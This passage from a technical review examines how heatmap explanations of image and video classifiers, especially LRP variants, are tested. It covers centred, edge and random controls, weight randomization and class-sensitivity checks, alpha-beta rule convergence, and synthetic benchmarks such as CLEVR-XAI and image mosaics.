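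They also tested whether the region mattered to the classifier by replacing it with the corresponding pixels from an image of another class. The last column for each class shows, in percentage points, how much more often this changed the decision than replacing a region of the same shape elsewhere.

| Region | Beagle: share inside box | Beagle: net change of decision | School bus: share inside box | School bus: net change of decision |
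|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 71.8% | – | 60.0% | – |
| Random disc | 90.3% | 12 | 73.6% | 10 |
| Centred disc | 95.7% | 24 | 81.6% | 6 |
| AttnLRP | 90.1% | 88 | 87.2% | 83 |

For beagles, the centred disc localizes better than AttnLRP, and the random disc does as well as AttnLRP. For school buses, AttnLRP beats both discs. The samples are small (43 beagle and 49 school bus images), but the 95% intervals for AttnLRP and the centred disc on beagles do not overlap. Using outlines instead of boxes does not reverse the beagle result, though only 11 of the beagle images have outlines.

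The replacement test separates AttnLRP from the discs far more clearly. Removing the region AttnLRP highlights nearly always changes the decision, while removing a disc seldom does. AttnLRP's beagle heatmaps therefore contain information about the classifier that the localization score does not capture. Tredowicz and colleagues also pasted each region into an image of another class, with less consistent results. For beagles, the centred disc produced a net change of 33 points, compared with 17 for AttnLRP. For school buses, AttnLRP produced a net change of 59 points, compared with 35 for the disc.

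The random disc covers the middle of the image more often than the corners because it has to fit inside the image. A disc with a quarter of the image's area must have its centre within the middle 44% of the width and height. If the disc could instead cross one edge and continue at the opposite one, the average share of its area inside the box would equal the box's share of the image. The difference between the random disc and the whole image, 18.5 points for beagles and 13.6 for school buses, is therefore partly due to the disc's central position.

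Kohlbrenner and colleagues did not test a centred map, but a further test on twenty randomly chosen ImageNet classes suggests what one might have scored. The centred disc had 72.1% of its area inside the boxes, equivalent to a μ of 0.721, slightly more than the 0.714 of their best composite on ImageNet. The comparison is only approximate, because the images, the networks and the spread of the heatmaps all differ. Still, it makes the composite's ImageNet score weak evidence that its heatmaps reflect the classifier. The VOC results may be stronger evidence, because the objects are smaller and often off centre.

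#### Centred controls in video

A heatmap can also score better on a test of faithfulness by highlighting the center of the image. In *READ*, Trędowicz and colleagues applied a form of the insertion-deletion score to video classifiers. The next table gives the results for regions within the frames of three video datasets. MambaLRP is a version of LRP for the type of network they studied.

| Map | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
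|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |

The centred map beats the random one on all three datasets, most clearly on Something-Something V2, which shows people handling objects. An object in the middle of the frame is likely to affect the classifier, so the centred map can identify influential pixels without using the classifier. MambaLRP's lead is too large for central position to explain.

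On video, the centre control can do worse than chance. COIN's annotators marked when each step of a procedure begins and ends. The centre control picked a frame within the marked step in only 7% of clips, while a random frame fell within it in about half. MambaLRP's highest-scoring frame fell within the step in 47% to 50% of clips, depending on the size of the network, which is no better than random on this measure. MambaLRP did slightly better on the share of positive relevance within the step, with 0.55 to 0.57 against 0.50.

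MambaLRP also has a positional bias. On Kinetics-400, it gave the first frame the highest relevance in 67% of clips, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Trędowicz and colleagues connect this tendency to the order in which the network reads the frames. This can raise or lower the method's score, depending on where annotators marked the relevant part, and a centred control would not reveal the bias.

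### Edges and texture

An edge map marks places where brightness or colour changes sharply, so its score shows how well a heatmap could do by marking contours and texture alone.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, used this control for a classifier that recognizes AI-generated photographs. Their masks for 200 photographs marked the region that an editing tool was instructed to change, often by inserting an object. They did not test LRP, but compared three controls with heatmaps from other methods, including occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and measures the change in the classifier's output.

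| Map | Pointing game | Share of positive relevance inside the mask | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.216 | 0.462 |
| Edge | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.287 | 0.256 |

Pixel average precision measures how well a heatmap ranks the pixels inside the mask above the others. Occlusion beats the random map on all three scores, but it beats every control only on the share of relevance inside the mask. The edge map beats occlusion in the pointing game, and both of the stronger controls beat it on pixel average precision. The second column is close to μ, so a researcher who computed only μ and compared it with a random map would miss how well the edge map does.

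The size of the edit again affects the centred map's score. Its pixel average precision was 0.290 for the smallest edits and 0.925 for the largest, although the second figure comes from only eight photographs. Kuturin and colleagues note that a large edit is almost certain to be central.

### Untrained networks

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, found that an untrained classifier network with random weights can locate objects, even though it has learned nothing about them. They summed all the feature maps in the last layer of a ResNet-50, kept the locations with above-average values and derived a box from them. They counted the box as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

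| Network and method | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sum of feature maps | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-50, class activation mapping | 52.9% | 33.8% |
| ViT-Base, sum of feature maps | 50.9% | 40.5% |

Training improves the simple sum by less than four points on ResNet-50. Class activation mapping loses much more without training, because it weights the feature maps by the learned connections to a class. The sum works less well on an untrained vision transformer, which suggests that its performance without training depends partly on the convolutional architecture.

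A box around the whole image passes this test whenever the object's box covers at least half the image. By the calculation above, that is true of at least 38% of the ImageNet images that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used. If the images in the two studies are similar, object size could account for most of the untrained network's 48.2% success rate.

Cao and Wu suggest that texture accounts for the effect. Backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and they conjecture that ReLUs are more likely to set units to zero in smooth regions, increasingly so in deeper layers. As they expected, shortening the untrained network lowered its accuracy, to 41.3% with only the first stage. Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid or arctangent functions also lowered accuracy, to 45.5% and 36.6% respectively.

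Their other results do not fit the claim about zeros. The untrained network reached 51.0% with softplus, a function that never outputs exactly zero. ELU and SELU also did slightly better than ReLU. The effect may therefore need only a function that compresses negative values more than positive ones.

An untrained network is a relevant control for LRP because most propagation rules depend on the values of the units. For example, under the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, a unit with the value zero receives no relevance. If textured regions keep more units active regardless of the weights, LRP may also assign more relevance to those regions. Cao and Wu measured unit values, not relevance, so their results make this effect plausible but don't show how large it is. Measuring it requires computing LRP heatmaps on networks with randomized weights.

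### Choosing the control to beat

Each control accounts for only part of the object prior, so Kuturin and colleagues compare every method with the control that does best on the same images and the same score. They subtract the control's result from the method's on each image, which removes differences in difficulty between photographs. They then require the 95% interval for the average difference to lie entirely above zero.

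The best control can change with the score, as the results for the edge and centred maps show. It can also change with the dataset, as the difference between beagles and school buses shows. Comparing a method with only one control, chosen in advance, could therefore make the method look better than it is.

Kuturin and colleagues credit this rule to Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, a study of methods that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. Published results had suggested steady progress since class activation mapping, with accuracy on ImageNet rising from 43.6% to 48.7%. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of annotated images for tuning and its own best threshold for turning a heatmap into a box. Under these conditions, the five later methods showed no major improvement over class activation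 mapping, so much of the apparent progress had come from unequal tuning.

Choe and colleagues also explain why a correct heatmap can score lower than a control. Suppose a heatmap gives each patch of a photograph the exact probability that the image shows a duck, given what is in that patch. Ducks' feet are often hidden, while water is visible in most pictures of ducks, so the water may receive a higher value than the feet. Choe and colleagues prove that no threshold can separate the duck from its background when this happens. A centred disc might therefore score higher than the heatmap.

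Beating the best control is therefore evidence that a heatmap contains more than the tested parts of the object prior, but as Kuturin and colleagues stress, it does not establish that the heatmap is faithful. A faithful heatmap may also lose to the control if the classifier relies on the context.

### Comparing parts of one animal

Comparing two parts of the same object also reduces the effect of object size. Gibaru and Nyiri did this with 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using annotations that separate the animal from its background and mark its head with a box. They applied the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to every layer of VGG-16. In the median photograph, the head covered 21% of the image and received 51% of the pixel relevance. Per unit of area, the head received 2.5 times as much relevance as the body, and more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs.

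A uniform map would give a ratio of 1, and so would a map that filled in the animal's outline perfectly. The ratio of 2.5 therefore shows a preference within the animal that the animal's size cannot explain. The preference is more striking when compared with the background. The next table uses Gibaru and Nyiri's reported medians to divide each region's approximate share of the pixel relevance by its share of the area.

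| Region | Share of area | Share of pixel relevance | Relevance compared with a uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 51% | 2.4 times |
| Body | 26% | 27% | about the same |
| Background | 49% | 22% | 0.4 times |

The body receives about as much relevance as it would under a uniform map. If the mask covers the whole animal, μ is nearly 0.8, but almost all of the increase over a uniform map's score comes from the head.

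One would expect this pattern from a classifier that identifies breeds by their faces. However, an edge map might also favour the head, which has eyes, a nose and other sharp contours. Central position may contribute too. Gibaru and Nyiri left out 257 of the 581 photographs they examined because cropping to a central square had cut off part of the head, so the remaining heads are probably more central than those in the full collection. Computing the same ratio for an edge map and a centred disc would show how much of the factor of 2.5 is due to texture and position.

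## Checking that the heatmap depends on the trained weights and the chosen class

A heatmap can beat every control on localization without being faithful, so researchers also check whether it changes when they replace the trained weights with random numbers, or when they keep the weights but explain a different class. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot show what the trained classifier used for that class.

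### The weight randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that a simple edge detector produces images much like the heatmaps of some attribution methods. To detect such methods, they replaced the weights in a trained network's last layer with random numbers, then randomized the next layer down as well, and so on until every layer was random. At each stage they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. In another version of the test, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained.

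Randomizing the last layer is enough to make the classifier's answers meaningless, so a heatmap that stays the same after this change cannot help anyone find faults in the classifier. Guided backpropagation failed this test on every network and dataset, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Passing is much weaker evidence about a method than failing, because the test is only a necessary condition, one that Mucsányi and colleagues say even the most naive method should meet.

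Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images. These networks had learned nothing general about what a digit looks like, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

The result for gradient times input depends on how one compares the heatmaps, and so does the result for the basic rule of LRP, which is equivalent in a ReLU network without biases. In an example from the image classifier Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The absolute values of the relevances kept much of their original ranking, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the signs were included.

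This can mislead anyone who relies on attribution localization. Suppose a heatmap has only positive relevance, with 60% of it on the object, so μ is 0.6. If randomization keeps the magnitude of each pixel's relevance but makes its sign positive or negative with equal probability, about half the relevance in each region stays positive, so μ is still about 0.6.

### Why αβ heatmaps converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the αβ rule fails the randomization test too, and they explain why with matrices. With α = 1 and β = 0, passing relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix Z. The entry in row i and column j is zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺, the share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i. The heatmap is the product of all these matrices, applied to the relevance at the output:

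R(pixels) = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ R(output)

Because none of the entries is negative, the heatmaps for different classes grow more alike with each step down. For example, in a network with two units in every layer, the first unit might send 0.6 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.4 to the second, while the second unit sends 0.2 and 0.8. "Cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit and "dog" with all of it on the second. The table compares this with the matrix that the basic rule gave for the lower layer of the earlier two-input network, which has negative entries (2 and −1 in the first row, −1 and 2 in the second).

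| Layers passed | αβ rule, cat | αβ rule, dog | Basic rule, cat | Basic rule, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.28, 0.72 | 5, −4 | −4, 5 |
| 3 | 0.376, 0.624 | 0.312, 0.688 | 14, −13 | −13, 14 |

Under the αβ rule, each layer shrinks the difference between the two classes' heatmaps to 40% of its previous size, and both heatmaps approach the same values, 1/3 and 2/3. After ten layers they differ by about 0.0001. The basic rule keeps the heatmaps different, but its relevances grow quickly and cancel each other out.

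Real layers have different matrices, but Sixt and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under fairly general conditions. Each column of the product is a mixture of the columns from the step before, with no negative weights, so it must lie between them. The columns therefore form an ever narrower cone, and in the limit they all point in one direction, c. The product then has the form cγᵀ, a matrix of rank 1, and it turns any starting relevance v into a multiple of c:

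(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv)c

The layers near the output can then change only the overall size or sign of the heatmap. The direction c depends on the image and the lower layers, so the heatmap still depends on training. But it loses the information from the upper layers, which do the most to separate one class from another.

The theorem excludes sequences whose limit has a zero column or two columns at right angles. This exclusion covers the two-input network under the αβ rule, because each hidden unit sends all its relevance to a different input. Convolutions slow the convergence. A 1 × 1 convolution mixes only the channels at one location, so relevance converges separately at each location. Overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions gradually extend the convergence across the image.

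#### Which variants converged

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence on 200 ImageNet photographs. They started LRP from pairs of random relevance vectors instead of a logit, then compared the directions of the two results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same. Every method they tested that changes the backpropagation rule reached at least 0.99, except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance mix.

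| LRP variant | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule throughout | does not converge | does not converge |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 1 | converges | converges |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 2 | converges | converges |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 5 | converges less, but noisy | converges considerably |
| Composite, α = 1 or 2 | converges within the convolutions | converges |

Convergence can also occur in a shallow network. On a network of only six layers, the median similarity for α = 1 was above 0.999999. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 divided the methods into the same two groups. The heatmaps of the converging methods stayed almost unchanged even when some convolutional layers were random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) likewise shows an LRP heatmap of a bird that keeps its structure after several blocks of layers were randomized.

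The composite only partly fixes the problem. On VGG-16, its heatmaps do change with the weights, because the basic rule in the fully connected layers preserves differences. But Sixt and colleagues found that these layers mostly strengthen or weaken whole regions and cannot change which details stand out within a region. Strengthening or weakening regions may be enough to move relevance from the dog to the cat, and so to raise the localization score. But because these layers cannot change the details within a region, a clear fur pattern in the "tiger cat" heatmap is weak evidence that the upper layers relied on fur.

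Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ rule, and the proof doesn't cover it, since its matrices contain negative entries. These entries shrink as γ grows, so a large γ may bring the problem back.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these failures more favourably, arguing that the heatmaps represent the information the network used from the image, not a score for each pixel. It also notes that such methods have detected spurious correlations. Such a heatmap could still reveal that a classifier responds to a source tag, but it would not establish which class the tag supports.

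### What random upper layers leave intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, agree in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a heatmap should respond to the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much it responds. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several LRP variants changed less under randomization than those from three gradient-based methods. But guided backpropagation and these LRP variants did substantially better in a test of faithfulness that blurred the most relevant patches and measured the fall in the class score.

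Part of the explanation is the similarity measure. Most of these studies use structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 for identical images. One of its factors is, apart from a small constant,

2 · covariance of A and B / (variance of A + variance of B)

Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so pure noise gets nearly the best possible result in the randomization test. Adding noise to a real heatmap also improves its result. Suppose a heatmap consists of a pattern with variance 1 and noise with variance 3, and randomization changes only the noise. The covariance is 1 and each variance is 4, so the factor is (2 × 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.25, compared with 1 without the noise. The basic rule's good results may therefore come partly from the noise in its shattered gradients.

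Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a smooth patch of lake, no upper layer can respond to it, whether trained or random, so the patch should have no relevance in either case. They kept the trained weights in the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomized everything above layer 12 five times. Grass, skin and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant each time, while faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent.

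Strongly active units also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, but one group's values are five times as high. If the stronger group's total contribution to a unit above is positive, then by a theorem in the paper, the weaker group contributes more only about 6% of the time.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, most of the signal bypassed the random weights, so the logits stayed strongly correlated with their original values. Because the classifier had barely changed, a completely different heatmap would have misrepresented it.

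Because of these arguments, a poor ranking in the randomization test is only weak evidence against a method, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect the heatmap at all. The arguments do not rebut the case against the αβ rule, however, because Sixt and colleagues used random relevance vectors, left every weight and activation unchanged, and found that the results still converged.

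The good faithfulness results could also occur in that case. In a photograph with one main object, a heatmap of strongly active features will pick out many pixels that matter to the predicted class, even if it would look the same for every other class. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem partly because ImageNet labels only one class per image.

#### Later revisions of the test

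Whether a method passes can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that combine two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The two networks' heatmaps should therefore highlight different objects, and both should differ from a random network's heatmap. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass this version of the test. Guided backpropagation may therefore fail on ordinary photographs partly because the trained and random networks both respond to the only object there.

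*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes that address the noise. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the heatmap becomes when all the weights are randomized at once. Pure noise should fail this version because it is equally complex before and after randomization.

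### Explaining two classes in one image

To test whether the heatmap depends on the chosen class, the analyst keeps the trained weights, takes an image with a cat and a dog, computes a heatmap for each class's logit and compares the two. The forward pass is the same for both, so any difference must come from how LRP propagates relevance back from the two logits. For the αβ rule with α = 1 on VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues show heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that are practically identical.

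Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found this on three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used the box rule in the first layer and the αβ rule with α = 1 above it. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for a set of ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. All four heatmaps were almost the same and marked the same foreground objects.

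Gu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of active units. Relevance can reach only units that were active and selected by max pooling, and these units are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. The basic rule has the same restrictions, yet its heatmaps changed when computed for a random class instead of the true one. The pattern of active units limits where relevance can go, but convergence better explains why the amounts of relevance also agree across classes.

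A method can produce different heatmaps for two classes without being class-discriminative, because the heatmaps may differ only in their noise. In the photograph of the Bernese mountain dog and the tiger cat, Kohlbrenner and colleagues judge that the basic rule puts relevance in much the same areas for both animals. Its noise can still vary with the class, which would lower the SSIM between the two heatmaps even if the overall location of the relevance stayed the same.

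Object masks offer a better comparison. If the dog's mask holds 60% of the positive relevance in the "dog" heatmap and 20% in the "cat" heatmap, the method has moved relevance in the right direction. The dog's size and position cannot explain this difference, because the mask is the same in both cases. If the mask holds 60% in both heatmaps, the μ of 0.6 for "dog" does not show that the heatmap is specific to the dog logit.

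### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a second heatmap that stands for everything except the chosen class:

R(contrastive) = max(0, R(class) − R(others))

They propose two ways to compute the second heatmap. One distributes the chosen class's logit equally among the other classes and runs LRP from those classes. The other keeps the chosen class but reverses the signs of its weights in the last layer, so that relevance goes to the units that lowered its logit. In both cases, subtracting one heatmap from the other cancels whatever they share.

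The effect can be strong. In the earlier example with two units per layer, the relevances after three layers were 0.376 and 0.624 for "cat" and 0.312 and 0.688 for "dog". Subtracting "dog" from "cat" gives 0.064 and −0.064, and the negative value is then set to zero. If the first input is the cat, μ for "cat" rises from 0.376 to 1.

The new heatmap accounts for only 6.4% of the logit, so it no longer conserves relevance. It also shows only what favours "cat" over the alternatives. A feature that raises all the class logits by the same amount is missing from it, even if the cat logit depends on that feature. Because the method sets negative values to zero, the heatmap also contains no evidence against the class.

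Gu and colleagues report that contrastive LRP did better than LRP in the pointing game and in an ablation study. The gain in the pointing game is expected, because contrastive LRP removes relevance that every class shares. Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not prevent the convergence. After ten layers of the example, the subtraction would still give a μ of 1, but from a difference of only 0.0001. They object similarly to a related method that introduces negative entries only in the last layer, because adding fully connected layers below it would make the heatmaps insensitive to the class again.

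### Recent results for video classifiers

Trędowicz and colleagues applied both tests to state-space models, networks that process the patches of a video in sequence and update a running summary. They randomized all the weights at once, which avoids the objection that the lower layers remain trained. The table gives correlations between the original heatmap and the new one on Something-Something V2. Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and READ is the method the study introduces.

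| Map | All weights random | Runner-up class | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | – |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

MambaLRP clearly depends on the weights, since its correlation after randomization stayed below 0.09 on all three datasets and all three sizes of network. It also separates the predicted class from a random one, which Layer-CAM does not. The correlation of 0.70 between its heatmaps for the predicted class and the runner-up is harder to judge, because the runner-up is often a similar action and the two may well share much of their evidence.

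Integrated gradients has the lowest correlations but is not the most faithful method. On the same dataset, its insertion-deletion score within frames was 0.205, less than half of MambaLRP's. This supports Binder and colleagues' advice not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change.

### Wrong heatmaps that pass

MambaLRP's bias towards early frames shows that a heatmap can pass the randomization test and still put relevance in the wrong place. Trędowicz and colleagues gave the Something-Something V2 classifier 40 clips of pure noise, in which no frame contains more evidence than another. MambaLRP still gave less relevance to later frames, so the bias does not depend on what the clips show. The correlation between a frame's relevance and its position was −0.72, compared with 0.04 for a random map.

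A hypothetical method that computes a perfectly faithful heatmap and then flips it left to right would pass both tests, because the flipped heatmap changes with the weights and the class exactly as much as the original. Yet if a cow stands left of centre, the relevance for her head would land on the wrong side. If the cow's mask is instead symmetrical about the vertical midline of the image, even μ would stay the same.

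## Testing heatmaps where the evidence is known

Nobody can say for certain which pixels of an ordinary photograph a classifier relied on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by constructing the images, labels or network so that only certain pixels can lead to the right answer, or so that some pixels cannot affect the output. They then score heatmaps against a mask of the pixels that matter. How far the score can be trusted depends on how strong the argument is that the classifier uses those pixels.

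### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-rendered scenes of 3 to 10 simple solids placed at random on a grey floor. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The program that generates the question also identifies the object it asks about, so the object's mask can be generated automatically. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes and 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object.

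The network first applies four convolutional layers to the scene. It then combines every pair of locations with the encoded question, processes each pair and adds up the results. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored heatmaps only for those answers. They also reported separate results for answers the network gave a probability above 0.99999.

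The table shows mass accuracy, which is the share of relevance inside the mask, and rank accuracy, which is the share of the top-ranked pixels inside it. Excitation backpropagation is equivalent to the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer. The LRP row uses the same rule in every layer except the first, where it uses the box rule.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, target, confident answers | Rank, target, confident answers | Mass, all objects |
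|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

LRP puts most of its relevance on the target object, even though the scene contains several others. A map that favours the centre of the image would do badly here, because the target can be anywhere.

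However, the mass scores are higher than μ would be. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and kept the best one for each method. For mass accuracy, this usually meant squaring the relevances and adding the squares, which gives more weight to strong peaks. In the earlier 100-pixel example, 15 pixels inside the mask each had a relevance of 0.4 and 20 outside it each had 0.2, so μ was 0.6. Squaring the relevances raises the share inside the mask to 2.4/3.2 = 0.75.

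They also chose each method's settings by its score on these same questions. This choice decided the result for integrated gradients, which multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between each pixel and a reference image. With a black reference, it scored only 0.27 for both mass and rank. The best reference was a uniform image in the average colour of the scenes, which is close to the grey of the floor. Floor pixels differ little from this reference, so they receive little relevance whatever the network does. This probably accounts for much of the 0.97 for all objects.

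### Whether the mask is the evidence

To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may have to examine other objects and rule them out. Relevance on a large cyan sphere nearby could then be correct, although the benchmark counts it as an error. Subtracting the target's score from the score for all objects gives the share of (squared) relevance on the other objects, which is 0.11 for LRP and 0.26 for integrated gradients. Both methods put only 0.03 or 0.04 on the background. LRP therefore scores higher because it gives less relevance to the other objects, which is an advantage only if the network really makes little use of them.

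Arras and colleagues defend the mask using questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for these questions, close to the 0.85 for all simple questions. They conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question. But a network asked for the colour of the small metal sphere still has to find that sphere among the other objects. They also infer what the network uses from the same heatmaps they are testing. A more direct check would be to remove another object from the scene and measure how much the logit changes.

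The ambiguity is explicit in the benchmark's 100,000 complex questions. For a question that asks for the colour of the metal cube to the left of the brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains the cube and the sphere. The widest mask that still depends on the question also contains everything left of the sphere and any other objects involved in the search. LRP's mass accuracy rises from 0.82 with the narrowest mask to 0.91 with the widest, while that of integrated gradients rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Most of LRP's lead therefore disappears if the network uses every object involved in the search.

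Shadows are another gap. The masks leave them out, although, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, a shadow can reveal an object's shape.

These results seem to conflict with the randomization tests, which guided backpropagation fails and Grad-CAM passes. Here guided backpropagation does far better than Grad-CAM, and the two methods that do best on the target object use the αβ rule, which produces converging heatmaps in deep classifiers. Arras and colleagues tested a network with only 12 layers, and they suggest that convergence may matter mainly in very deep networks.

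Another possible explanation is the task. A new question changes the values of the units above the convolutions, so even a rule that discards most information about the chosen output could send relevance to a different object. In an ordinary classifier, the units have the same values whichever class LRP explains, so success on CLEVR-XAI doesn't show that the αβ rule is class-discriminative in such a classifier.

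### Mosaics of several classes

Rao, Böhle and Schiele introduced tests for ordinary classifiers in 2022 and added LRP in an extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two mosaic, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they measured the share of positive relevance in the matching cell, which is μ with that cell as the mask.

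The mosaic removes the object prior from the average score. If a heatmap is the same for all four classes, its four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25, whether its relevance lies in the centre, along edges or on the largest object. Only heatmaps that change with the class can average higher.

LRP localized better than all the other methods on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues used a composite with the ε rule in the fully connected layers, the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutions and the box rule in the first layer. When the γ rule replaced the αβ rule, localization depended heavily on γ. It was poor at the pixels for values up to 0.01 but good for 0.1 and 0.25.

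They attribute the good results to the top of the network. The ε rule already separates the cells well at the last convolutional layer, and rules that favour positive contributions then preserve the sign of the relevance down to the pixels. This fits the earlier finding that a composite's upper layers mostly act on whole regions. The mosaic tests only whether a heatmap picks the right region, so a good score does not show that the details are faithful.

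#### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient methods to the pixels. Grad-CAM therefore explains only the top of the network, which is easier. When Rao and colleagues applied every method at the same layers, the difference in localization largely disappeared. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input localized about as well as Grad-CAM. At the pixels, most of the methods related to Grad-CAM had median scores below 0.25, the score of a uniform map. LRP scored highly at every depth.

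Heavy blurring also helped integrated gradients computed at the pixels, which then localized better on VGG-19 than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The unblurred heatmap must therefore have contained information about the right cell, hidden by noise. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG-19 but not on networks with batch normalization.

In a mosaic, some of the evidence for a class may lie outside that class's cells. If two cells show different breeds of dog, features of one breed may raise the logit for the other, and relevance in the "wrong" cell would then be faithful. This is less likely, but still possible, when the classifier is highly confident about each photograph on its own.

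### Networks that cannot see part of the image

To remove this doubt, Rao and colleagues passed each cell through the convolutions separately and gave each one its own classification layers. Other cells then cannot influence that cell's logits, so any relevance assigned outside the cell when explaining those logits is certainly wrong. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

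LRP and the gradient methods scored almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero, and the basic, ε, αβ and γ rules send no relevance through a weight of zero. A faithful method must pass this test, but a method can also pass while putting relevance in the wrong place within the cell.

Grad-CAM failed by marking both photographs of the repeated class. It averages the gradients over the whole feature map and applies the resulting weight everywhere, including places the classification layers ignore. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the same fault in a network trained on ImageNet with some weights fixed at zero, so that a blind strip covering the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% without the strip. On images with one object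 in the strip and another above it, Grad-CAM highlighted the strip, while HiResCAM, a variant that does not average the gradients, did not highlight it at all. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LRP.

LRP's success depends on how the network is written, however. Rao and colleagues added a layer that leaves every output unchanged but sends almost all of the αβ rule's relevance to the disconnected cells. One new unit adds up the activity D in those cells, another computes −D, and the next layer adds both to the original signal s:

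s + D − D = s

Suppose s = 1 and D = 9. The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative term, so it assigns 1/10 of the relevance to the correct cell and 9/10 to cells that cannot affect the output. Under the basic rule, the two new units receive 9 and −9 times the relevance, which cancel at the disconnected cells.

Ordinary networks may also learn to subtract one signal from another, even though nobody would train one with this extra layer on purpose. If they do, how the rules treat cancellation affects their heatmaps too.

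### Tasks with a known rule

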